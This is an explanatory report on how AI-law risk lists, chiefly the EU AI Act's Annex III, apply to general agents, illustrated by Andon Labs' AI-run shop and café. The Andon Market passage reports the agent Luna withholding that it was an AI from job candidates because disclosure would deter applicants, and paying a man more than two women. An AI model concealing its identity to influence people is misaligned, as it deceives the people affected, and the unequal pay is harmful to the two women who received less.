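# How risk lists in AI law apply to general agents whose single task crosses hiring, finance and law

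## How AI laws decide when duties apply

A risk list in AI law names the uses of AI that legislators consider serious enough to need strict rules. The best-known is Annex III of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which covers eight areas, including employment. South Korea and several US states have their own lists. A company that builds software for a single task, such as ranking job applications, can usually tell before the first sale whether a list covers it. This is harder with general agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with tools towards a goal and are not built for one domain (an area of life that a law singles out, such as employment, credit or the administration of justice). A single instruction can take such an agent through recruitment, lending and legal work, and the company that sells it may not know in advance that this will happen.

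Every AI law that imposes duties needs a trigger, which is the test that decides whether those duties apply to an AI system, model or decision. Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk system (the Act's name for the systems that carry its main duties) has to manage risks, check its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Applying these duties to spam filters and chess programs would cost their makers money and bring little benefit. But a test that is too narrow lets harmful systems reach the public without checks. Companies also need to apply the test early, since a firm that cannot tell whether a law covers its product cannot budget for compliance.

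Legislators have used three kinds of trigger. With a list-based trigger, duties apply to the uses or kinds of decision that the law lists. For example, a program that filters job applications can fall under the EU Act's strict rules because Annex III includes recruitment. A principle-based trigger applies a general standard, such as fairness or the seriousness of the effect on a person, in every domain. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, whether they concern a job, a loan or anything else. A capability-based trigger depends on what a model or agent can do, regardless of how people use it. Because capability is hard to measure, legislators often use a proxy, such as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model.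 The EU Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer takes on extra duties unless it can rebut the presumption.

### What a trigger attaches to

Besides a test, a trigger needs an object, the thing to which a regulator applies the test. AI laws have used at least five.

- A model is the trained core of an AI product, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The 10^25 threshold applies to models.
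- A system is the product that a company builds around a model, with its interface, settings and connections to other software. The EU Act's high-risk rules apply to systems.
- A decision is an outcome for a particular person, such as the refusal of a loan. Several US state laws regulate the "consequential decision", a decision with a serious effect on a person in a named domain, in place of the system.
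- An action is a single thing that someone or something does, such as sending a message. A 2018 California law makes it unlawful to use an online bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.
- A company can be the object as well. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves some of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, on top of a compute threshold.

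The test a law uses and the object it applies that test to vary independently. The EU Act applies its list to systems and the state laws apply theirs to decisions, so the same list of domains can cover different things. The object also determines how early anyone can know whether duties apply. A developer knows a model's training compute by the end of training, and a company can classify a system before sale if it knows what the system is for. A decision doesn't exist until a person or a system makes it, so it may not be possible to know the answer before then.

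The EU Act makes it possible to classify AI systems before sale by assigning roles to the companies involved. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, for example an employer, uses the system under its own authority. The two roles are linked by the system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, marketing, terms and technical documentation. European product law already used this idea for goods such as medical devices, whose makers have to state what they are for. A company that advertises its software as a tool for ranking applicants has given it a purpose in recruitment. An "assistant for office work" has a much vaguer purpose, and its customers decide the specific uses.

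Often a third company trained the model. The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems built with them. These models can do many distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many systems.

### What a general agent is

A general agent is built around a model, which by itself only takes in text or images and produces more of them. A developer writes software that lets the model use tools such as a web browser, an email account, a phone line or a payment card. Permissions limit what the agent can do with each tool, for instance which mailbox it can open and how much money it can spend. A person then gives the agent a goal.

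From there the agent works in a loop. The software gives the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and the model produces the next action, such as an email to a supplier. The software sends the email, adds the reply to the record, and passes the record back to the model. This continues until the model's output marks the goal as complete or a person steps in. Nobody writes out the steps beforehand. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window). When the record exceeds that limit, older material drops out, and the agent continues without it unless the software has stored it elsewhere and retrieves it.

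An agent's permissions are a better guide to what it may end up doing than its description. An agent with a browser, a mailbox and a payment card can buy office chairs, but it can also use the same tools to advertise a job and hire somebody.

### Andon Labs' shop and café

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, opened a shop in the city called Andon Market and put an agent named Luna in charge. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also had a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security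 cameras, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*.

That goal soon led to hiring, because a shop needs someone to open the door and software cannot do it. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026), the founders say that the agent wrote a job listing, posted it on Indeed and other sites, and invited 20 candidates to a phone interview while they watched and did not intervene. According to Petersson, the agent made some offers about three minutes into the call and turned down people with computer science backgrounds because they had never worked in retail. It disclosed that it was an AI when candidates asked directly, but not always otherwise. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes the agent's explanation that leading with this fact in an advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". The founders had told the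 New York Times that they wanted to see what happens when an agent manages people, so the deployer expected its agent to act as an employer, even though the only goal it set was profit.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports two full-time hires, while Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) and the New York Times report three. The agent paid the one man $24 an hour and the two women $22, and when a reporter asked why, it said the man had more experience. Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employed all of them and guaranteed their pay. The company wrote in its launch post, which blooloop quotes, that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added "For now" and predicted that such guarantees would become impossible as people dropped out of the loop.

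Luna made many errors. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and listed the surplus as merchandise. It chose a painter for the storefront who turned out to be in Afghanistan. It scheduled staff so badly that the shop closed for three days in its first weeks. By late April it had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken $2,000 in sales. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs, but the agent was offline and the employee had no authority to accept payment. After about two weeks of email, the mugs arrived broken.

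A worker was dismissed in August after being late for 17 of 23 shifts, The Next Web reports. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it reviewed the worker against the policy only after people at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. It then recommended parting ways. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna carried out the termination itself. Pirate Wires and The Next Web both say that people did, and Pirate Wires adds that they did so because the agent had recommended a conversation. Their version is more specific and probably right. Either way, it is hard to say who made the decision, because Luna proposed the dismissal, but a person prompted the review and other people approved the recommendation. Finding a successor took less time, and Luna recommended a candidate who had missed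 the first interview.

Andon Labs runs a similar second business, a café in Stockholm, where the EU AI Act applies. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reports that an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, arranged the café's electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff on LinkedIn and Indeed. Lichtenberg adds that Mona screened the CVs, interviewed by phone and made the offers. According to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, Mona hired the barista Kajetan Grzelczak. The café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, according to Petersson, although Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces.

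Mona's purchasing was no better than Luna's. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own post, which also lists 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes meant for fresh sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, because the agent has no trace of an old order once the order drops out.

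Nearly all of this comes from Andon Labs or from interviews with its staff, and the company gains from the attention. Barmann calls the shop a stunt but also a possible sign of things to come. Petersson's claim that the businesses run without a human decision-maker is too strong for the dismissal, because people prompted the review and made the final decision. The claim holds up better for the hiring, since several reports agree on the sequence of events and nobody describes a human choosing the staff. An agent with a general goal and ordinary office tools can therefore take a recruitment from advertisement to offer in the United States and the EU, though this doesn't show that it recruits well.

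### One task in eight steps

Andon Labs built and ran its own agents and watched every step. Most firms will buy an agent from another company and watch it much less. Consider an invented firm of 12 people that subscribes to a general agent. A software company sells the agent for all kinds of office work and has built it on a third company's model. The firm's owner gives the agent access to the firm's email, accounts and electronic signature, and types one instruction: hire a bookkeeper within a budget of €60,000 and get everything signed.

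1. It targets the job advert, choosing which users of a job site will see it.
2. It ranks the 140 applications that come in.
3. It interviews the strongest applicants and draws up a shortlist.
4. It checks the finalist's credit history, since the bookkeeper will handle the firm's money.
5. It sets the pay and makes the offer.
6. The new bookkeeper asks for a €2,000 advance on salary, and the agent decides whether to grant it.
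7. It drafts the employment contract and signs it for the firm.
8. A rejected applicant sends a legal complaint, and the agent answers it and settles the claim.

Neither the owner nor the software company chose these steps individually, and the software company has no particular reason to know that this customer is hiring. A few years ago the owner's firm might have bought an applicant-ranking tool, ordered a credit report from an agency, downloaded a contract template and called a lawyer about the complaint. Each of those suppliers knew what it was selling and could look up the rules for it. Here one product does all the work, and information from one step can affect later ones. The credit report from step 4 is still in the agent's record when it considers the advance in step 6, and the complaint in step 8 is about a rejection that the same agent made. These facts would be the same whether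 the firm was in Stockholm, Denver or Seoul.

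## The case for listing risky uses in advance

EU legislators wanted strict rules for a small part of AI and light ones for the rest, and they used a list to separate the two. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, says that most AI systems pose "limited to no risk". It singles out cases such as hiring decisions and claims for public benefits, where people may be unable to find out why software reached its result and so whether it treated someone unfairly. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the list in much more detail. They say that a closed list keeps the rules "targeted and proportionate" and spares most systems in the same areas of life from needless burdens. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

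### Eight areas and a closed list of uses

Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Under each area it names particular uses, and only those uses count. Essential services, for example, includes software used to decide who gets public benefits, score people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance or rank emergency calls. Software that prices car insurance belongs to the same area but is not on the list, and a regulator cannot add it just because it resembles a listed use.

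The European Commission's examples show how narrowly the wording defines high-risk uses. Credit scoring counts only when the system evaluates people, so a program that analyzes a company's balance sheet is not covered. Neither is a check on an owner who backs the company's loan, because the company is the borrower. An accounting firm's AI for detecting money laundering is outside the law enforcement area because the firm is meeting its own legal duties, not working for the police. Software that scans and tallies ballots is not high-risk either, since the listed use is influencing how people vote.

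### Intended purpose decides

A system falls under a listed use if that use is part of its intended purpose, so the same technology can be listed for one purpose and not for another. At an automated border gate, a system that compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport chip only confirms an identity, and the Commission does not count it as high-risk. If the system also compares the face with a database of wanted criminals, it becomes remote biometric identification, which is on the list.

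The provider has to apply this test before it sells the system or puts it into service. Adding a human reviewer does not change the result. A tool that ranks job applicants is a recruitment tool whether or not a manager reads the ranking, and human oversight can't exempt a system from the high-risk label because it is one of the duties that follow from the label. A provider also can't avoid the label by describing its product as suitable for every purpose, because the Commission reads a purpose without limits as including the listed uses.

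### The filter and the profiling bar

Some software is part of a listed use but has little effect on anyone, such as a program that renames the files in a recruitment folder. Article 6(3) of the Act therefore exempts listed systems that do narrow, preparatory or checking work. This exemption is usually called the filter, and a system needs to meet only one of its four conditions. In its draft guidelines, the Commission treats these conditions as the only grounds for exemption, so a provider cannot argue more generally that its product is harmless. The Commission also wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly.

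| Condition | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The system does a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking files or marking them as more or less useful |
| It improves the result of work that a person has finished | Suggesting clearer wording for campaign texts that people wrote | Replacing a person's decision with a substantially different one |
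| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| It prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a type of claim | Recommending how to decide a particular claim |

The idea behind all four is that the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

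A listed system that profiles people cannot use the filter, however small its task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, health or reliability. AI processing is always automated, so the provider has to ask whether the system uses personal data and whether it uses them to evaluate people. The European Commission gives the example of a customs system that assesses the risk of a shipment from its container number, route and payment method. That system evaluates goods, so it does not profile. A system that looks for inconsistencies in a firm's past hiring loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters who conducted the interviews, even if it seems to meet the third condition in the table. The bar is especially important in employment and credit because most tools there are meant to evaluate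 someone, and a program that scores applicants will almost always be profiling them.

Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies, without prior approval from any authority. Before release, a provider must register the system in an EU database and document its intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why it does no profiling. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can later request this document, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

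### The timetable

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date is now 2 August 2028 for AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where EU safety law requires an outside body to check the product. Andon Labs therefore had no high-risk duties to meet when Mona hired baristas in Stockholm.

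A provider that lawfully sold the first unit of a type and model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The legislators agreed to the delay because the supporting work was late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service last updated in October 2026, traces the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply, which the Commission requested in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

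### How the list changes

Article 7 of the Act lets the Commission add, modify or remove uses through a delegated act, a legal measure it issues under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. It can add a use only within one of the eight existing areas, and only if the use poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already there. The criteria include the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the kind of data it processes and the harm it has done or could do. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

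Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of uses needs to change. The Commission reviews the eight areas by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. Adding a new area takes an ordinary amendment to the Act.

The first yearly review ended in May 2026 with no change. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes a consultation that drew 547 responses. About a fifth of respondents wanted more uses or areas, and most did not want to remove anything. Many national governments saw no need for amendments, largely because the rules had not started to apply and nobody had experience with them. The Commission had not used its Article 7 power by then, and the amending law of July 2026 left Annex III as it was. Another assessment is due in 2026.

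### What a list buys

With a list, a provider can find out before release whether the high-risk duties apply to its product, without having to predict how much harm the product will do. The answer is also the same in every member state. But most of the standards are missing, so a company that knows its system is high-risk still can't be sure what will satisfy a regulator.

Lists also concentrate compliance costs on the listed uses. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk, and that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000. In a 2023 count, the appliedAI initiative in Munich classified 106 systems used in companies under the draft law and found 18% high-risk, 42% not high-risk and 40% unclear. That sample does not represent the whole market, and legislators later added the filter, which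 should have moved some systems out of the high-risk category. Still, the 2021 estimate was probably too low if even a modest part of the unclear group turns out to be high-risk. Some critics consider the burden too heavy anyway. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only gave Brussels more time.

The democratic argument for a list is harder to quantify. Deciding that a rejected job application deserves more protection than a bad film recommendation is a judgement about values, which engineers cannot settle by measurement. With Annex III, the elected Parliament and the member states' governments made that judgement in public, before companies built their products around it. Under a general standard, officials and judges make more of these judgements, one case at a time. A list is also easy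 to enforce, because an authority can start from a provider's brochure and terms of service without having to test the model.

### When a detailed rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law and economics scholar Louis Kaplow explains when this kind of advance detail is worthwhile. He distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, as with a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to study the problem first, but standards take more work to apply because each driver has to guess what a court would consider reasonable and each court has to decide. The choice therefore depends mostly on how often the law will apply.

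Suppose, using invented figures, that regulators spend €2 million deciding in advance whether recruitment software needs strict rules. Each software company then spends €2,000 checking the list instead of €20,000 on lawyers to estimate how a regulator might apply a general standard. The list saves each company €18,000, so it costs less overall than the standard once 112 companies have used it. If only ten companies ever sold such software, the standard would be cheaper.

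Screening applicants and scoring borrowers pass this test easily, since firms do both constantly and in much the same way. An unusual combination of jobs that one customer gives to one agent fails it, and nobody would write a rule for it. But the steps in a one-off task can still be routine, such as ranking 140 applications in the bookkeeper example.

Kaplow also argued, against the common view, that rules need not be crude. Lawmakers can make a rule as detailed as they like if they are willing to do the work. The EU has done quite a lot of it. Annex III takes up a few pages, while the draft guidelines on it run to almost 150. Part of the reason is that the filter's key words, "narrow" and "preparatory", are standards inside a rule, and the Commission has had to explain them through examples. The more of this work it does before December 2027, the closer the Act will come to the certainty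 that lawmakers wanted.

### Abstract judgements and missing uses

One objection concerns how the EU chose the uses on its list. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but that legislators and the Commission assessed the risks in the abstract and never published a method for calculating them. Article 7 requires a new use to be as risky as those on the list, which is hard to test without such a method.

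This is a fair criticism of how the list was made, but it isn't a reason to prefer a general standard. Gasiola and colleagues worry most about leaving the method to providers and deployers, who benefit from a low risk result and could adjust their measurements to get one, which they call "risk hacking". A law that asked every company to judge the seriousness of its own system would allow more of this than Annex III, where providers use their own judgement mainly in applying the filter. Their argument supports publishing a method and keeping the decision with public bodies.

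The complaint that lists miss new uses has better evidence, much of it from the European Commission's own review. Officials examined 3,791 incidents that an OECD monitor had collected from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and a third of those, somewhat under 400, belonged to the eight areas. The listed uses probably covered a substantial portion of these, including CV scanning and a program that wrongly flagged people on housing benefit for fraud. But a "considerable number" belonged to one of the areas without clearly matching any listed use, and many of these involved political deepfakes. The size of the gap is unknown because the Commission gives no exact figures and the monitor relies on short summaries of press reports from around the world.

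The consultation also produced other candidates: tenant screening, access to phone and energy contracts, other types of insurance, debt collection, and chatbots that offer companionship or mental support. The Commission chose to monitor all of these and add none. Officials write that a use must pose "demonstrable and comparable risk", and that novelty or public concern is not enough. Article 7 may also not allow the Commission to add some of the candidates. Mental health is not one of the eight areas, so covering most support chatbots would probably require new legislation.

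The delay makes the evidence problem worse because the Commission wants experience with the high-risk rules before it changes the list, and that experience cannot begin until December 2027. The Commission must report on its Article 7 power about 11 months later, nine months before the power's first five-year term ends.

A list can change faster when politicians want it to. In the same review, the Commission found that the Act's separate list of banned practices did not cover AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. The July 2026 amendments banned both, with effect from 2 December 2026. Legislators used a full amendment that was already under negotiation, and the bans had wide public support, whereas tenant screening has no comparable momentum.

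### Brazil's list with criteria

Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, is an attempt to make a list easier to extend. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which could change it. The Senate's version has a list much like Annex III, covering uses in hiring, education, essential services, justice and critical infrastructure, and it also names some in health care and self-driving vehicles. It tasks regulators, coordinated by the national data protection authority, with identifying further high-risk uses. They must consider the likelihood and severity of harm, along with criteria such as the scale of use, discrimination, effects on vulnerable groups and whether people can reverse the damage.

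The main difference from the EU is that these criteria do not tie regulators to a fixed set of areas. Under such a law, an authority could add mental health chatbots without waiting for parliament. Companies would have less certainty, because a product could be added to the list after launch for reasons its maker had to guess. Legislators would also have less control over the list, though the Senate did use its control before the vote, when it removed social networks' recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list.

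## How the EU list reaches a general agent

Annex III has no entry for general agents, but the European Commission treats an agent offered for general use as offered for the listed uses too. This applies even if the provider sells it for "office work" and names none of those uses. If the provider rules them out and a customer uses the agent to recruit anyway, Article 25 of the Act can make the customer the provider. The legal outcome therefore depends heavily on the wording of terms and brochures. Legislators tried several other arrangements before choosing this one.

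### From the 2021 proposal to the final Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal assumed that a system came with a purpose. This suited products such as CV scanners, but the proposal contained nothing on systems without a fixed use. Its rule for people who changed a system's purpose covered only systems that were already high-risk, so it did not clearly apply to a company that used a general language tool to rank applicants.

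Slovenia, which chaired the Council of national governments in the second half of 2021, tried to fill this gap in a compromise text that November. Under a new Article 52a, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act. Anyone who then sold or used it for a regulated purpose would count as its provider. This would have left all the duties with the companies that bought general systems from their developers.

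The Council changed its mind in 2022, under the French and then the Czech presidency. Ministers adopted its negotiating position on 6 December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The new Articles 4a to 4c required a general-purpose system that might serve as a high-risk system, or as part of one, to meet the high-risk requirements once the Commission had adapted them to such systems. A provider could avoid these requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions or other accompanying information. It had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take steps to stop it.

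The Parliament preferred to regulate the underlying technology. Its June 2023 position put duties on developers of "foundation models", whatever the models were used for, and the negotiators kept the idea of regulating models in the deal they reached that December. The final Act drops Articles 4a to 4c and has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament's research service describes the Act as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

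A general agent contains a model but is itself a system, so the chapter on models does not settle its risk class. The final Act defines general-purpose AI systems as systems that are built on such models and can serve a variety of purposes, but it has no special rule for classifying them. Two provisions suggest that legislators expected some of them to be high-risk. Article 25 mentions a general-purpose system "which has not been classified as high-risk", which implies that others could be. Article 75 requires national authorities to work with the Commission's AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose system breaks the rules, if deployers can use that system directly for at least one high-risk purpose. Neither provision explains how such a system becomes high-risk.

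### Offering a system for everything

In paragraph 10 of its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the Act's term for uses outside that purpose that a provider should still expect. In paragraph 11, it asks providers to describe unambiguously what their system does and, if it suits several contexts, to describe those too.

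Paragraph 12 covers systems with several purposes and general-purpose systems. An authority that followed it would read everything the provider has published or agreed with customers about the product: instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable, and do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the authority would treat the listed uses as part of the intended purpose, which would make the system high-risk. The Commission adds that this applies in particular where the listed uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Both are easy to show for an agent with a browser and a mailbox, since Andon Labs' agents recruited staff with little more than those tools.

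A disclaimer alone does not exclude high-risk uses. Suppose the software company in the bookkeeper example forbids them in clause 14 of its terms, but its website has a video of the agent sorting CVs. In the Commission's view, the video outweighs the clause because the overall presentation promotes the use that the terms forbid. Limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all of the company's materials. A policy that allows hiring decisions if a person reviews them would not be an exclusion either, because human review does not change a system's purpose.

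All these requirements concern what the provider writes and shows. The Commission does not ask the provider to block the excluded uses technically, for example by making the agent refuse to rank applicants. Paragraph 12 also lacks the safeguards of the Council's old Article 4c, under which an exclusion failed if the provider had good reason to expect misuse. Much as in the Council's 2022 position, paragraph 12 covers general systems unless the provider opts out, but opting out is now easier.

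Providers will have a strong reason to opt out of the listed uses. The Commission does not specify which listed uses apply to a broadly marketed system, and the natural reading is every use the system can feasibly perform. The provider of a general office agent would then have to manage risks and check data for recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and benefit claims. Very few companies could do this well, and most would find it much cheaper to rewrite their materials to exclude these uses. A company could also keep one listed use, such as recruitment, comply with its rules and exclude the others.

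Paragraph 13 advises providers to ask the Commission's help desk or a national authority if in doubt. Since the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, the AI Office alone has supervised providers whose company or group developed both the model and the system built on it, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. National authorities supervise most other providers. The AI Office would therefore supervise OpenAI's own agent, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's agent built on an OpenAI model. Different supervisors could judge similar brochures differently, so the final wording of paragraph 12 matters more than the wording of a non-binding text usually would.

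### Linked agents as one system

Some agents are several systems working together, often with one agent that coordinates and hands parts of the job to the others. A company could sell recruitment software in which one agent extracts data from CVs, another compares the data with the job description and a third drafts the emails. It could then claim that each agent does only narrow or preparatory work and passes the filter.

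The Commission rules this out in paragraph 75. Several AI systems within a larger one count as a single system for classification if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The combined system is high-risk if its configuration is intended for a listed use. Parts of such a system that would pass the filter alone also lose their exemption when the combined system influences key aspects of the decision. The same applies to agents that work through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

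Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function stays eligible for the filter if it is genuinely separable and does not shape or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. An agent that books a meeting room after a manager has chosen whom to interview would probably qualify. Parts that a company puts into service independently and that contribute nothing to a high-risk purpose are outside the high-risk category altogether.

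The drafting is worse in paragraph 90, which returns to this point when discussing the filter. The Commission writes that a system cannot use the filter if it is part of complex interconnected systems, "such as agentic AI systems", but this time omits the condition about a high-risk purpose. It also cites paragraph 72, which is about the difference between people and companies, when it almost certainly meant paragraph 75. Anyone who read paragraph 90 alone could conclude that every agentic system is high-risk and that these paragraphs cover every general model.

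The rest of the text rules this out. The filter only exempts listed systems, so losing it makes no difference to a system that was never on the list. The Commission writes in paragraph 77 that a system whose intended purpose includes no listed use cannot be high-risk under Annex III. The "joint outputs" in paragraph 75 only help decide whether several parts count as one system, and that system still needs a listed purpose to be high-risk. A model on its own is not a system. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, also reads the rule as covering linked actions only where they serve a high-risk purpose.

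An agent that a company markets without limits would still be high-risk, but the reason is paragraph 12. The broad offer gives the agent a listed purpose, and under paragraph 75 the provider cannot then divide the agent into harmless pieces. If the provider has properly excluded the listed uses, the linked actions serve no listed purpose.

Paragraph 90 can still cause trouble for makers of small tools. For example, a program that converts CVs into a standard format does a narrow procedural task and, on its own, qualifies for the exemption. If an agent calls the program and then ranks the applicants, the program becomes part of a high-risk system under paragraph 75. If the agent only files the converted CVs in folders, paragraph 76 would normally leave the exemption in place, but paragraph 90, read literally, would remove it. The program's maker may not know which agents call it. The Commission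 could solve this by repeating the condition from paragraph 75 in the final version.

### The consultation

The Commission closed its consultation on 23 July 2026. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a private newsletter, reported that final guidelines were due at the end of the year. The Commission had probably not adopted them by late November, since *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covers its work on high-risk AI up to 24 November and does not mention them. The paragraphs on general agents may therefore still change.

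Companies mostly found the draft too broad. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups complained of legal uncertainty and feared that the Commission would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned clients in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, asked for clearer interpretations of key provisions and warned that several examples could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. Agents may get more attention later, since Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes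 companies and civil society, discussed them in November as a possible subject for its advice.

In the most specific legal objection to paragraph 12, DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce and industry, argued that the paragraph makes intended purpose hard to distinguish from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The distinction matters because, for Annex III systems, foreseeable misuse becomes relevant under the Act only after classification, when the provider of a high-risk system must address it in risk management. Under paragraph 12, foreseeable use becomes evidence of what the provider intended.

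The Commission could reply that a company that offers an agent for every office task has offered it for hiring, so using it to hire is not misuse. This argument works well against a provider that says nothing about hiring. It is weaker when the provider excludes hiring in its terms but an authority finds the rest of the provider's marketing too broad, because the authority would then be treating a use that the provider expressly ruled out as one that the provider intended.

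The July 2026 amendments help the critics. They ban the sale of an AI system if its intended purpose is to make sexual images of people without their consent, or if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators evidently knew how to make foreseeability count alongside purpose, but they added nothing similar to the classification rules for Annex III. A company could therefore argue in court that foreseeability has no role there.

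On the other hand, if a vague description were enough to keep a product off the list, the company with the vaguest description would have the fewest duties. This would defeat the Act's requirement that providers specify a purpose. The Commission's reading is probably sound when a provider sets no limits at all, but it is weaker when the provider has set limits that an authority considers badly expressed. The Court of Justice may well have to decide such a case.

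### When the customer becomes the provider

Suppose the software company has properly excluded the listed uses, but a customer recruits with the agent anyway. Article 25(1) of the Act covers distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties that take over a provider's role. The European Commission explains in paragraph 14 of the draft that this happens if one of them puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last rule expressly includes general-purpose systems, which fills the gap in the 2021 proposal.

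A deployer that becomes a provider takes on much heavier duties. The deployer of a high-risk system mainly has to follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs and inform the people affected. A provider must also run risk and quality management systems, assess whether the system conforms to the Act, register it and write its technical documentation, which a firm of 12 people can hardly do for an agent whose code it has never seen.

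Legislators did not specify what counts as changing the purpose. A customer who types an instruction does not change the documents in which the provider specified the purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) treats the use as decisive, so a user whose use is high-risk may take on the provider's obligations. This makes sense for an employer that has an agent rank applicants every week, but it is less clear for a shopkeeper who asks an agent to increase profits and later finds that it has advertised a job. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that should give more detail. The rule is not needed for a company that builds an agent for its own use, as Andon Labs did in Stockholm, because the company is the provider from the start.

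The rule on changed purposes applies only to systems that have not been classified as high-risk, so it does not cover an agent that is already high-risk because its maker markets it broadly. The maker remains the provider. How the maker presents the agent therefore determines whether a customer who recruits with it becomes the provider.

| How the software company presents the agent | Class under the draft guidelines | Role of a customer who recruits with it |
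|---|---|---|
| For any office task, with no limits | High-risk | Deployer |
| For any office task, with one clause in the terms against high-risk uses and a CV-sorting video on the website | High-risk | Deployer |
| For any office task, with the listed uses named and excluded in all materials | Not high-risk | Provider, if recruiting counts as changing the purpose |
| For processing invoices only | Not high-risk | Provider, if recruiting counts as changing the purpose |

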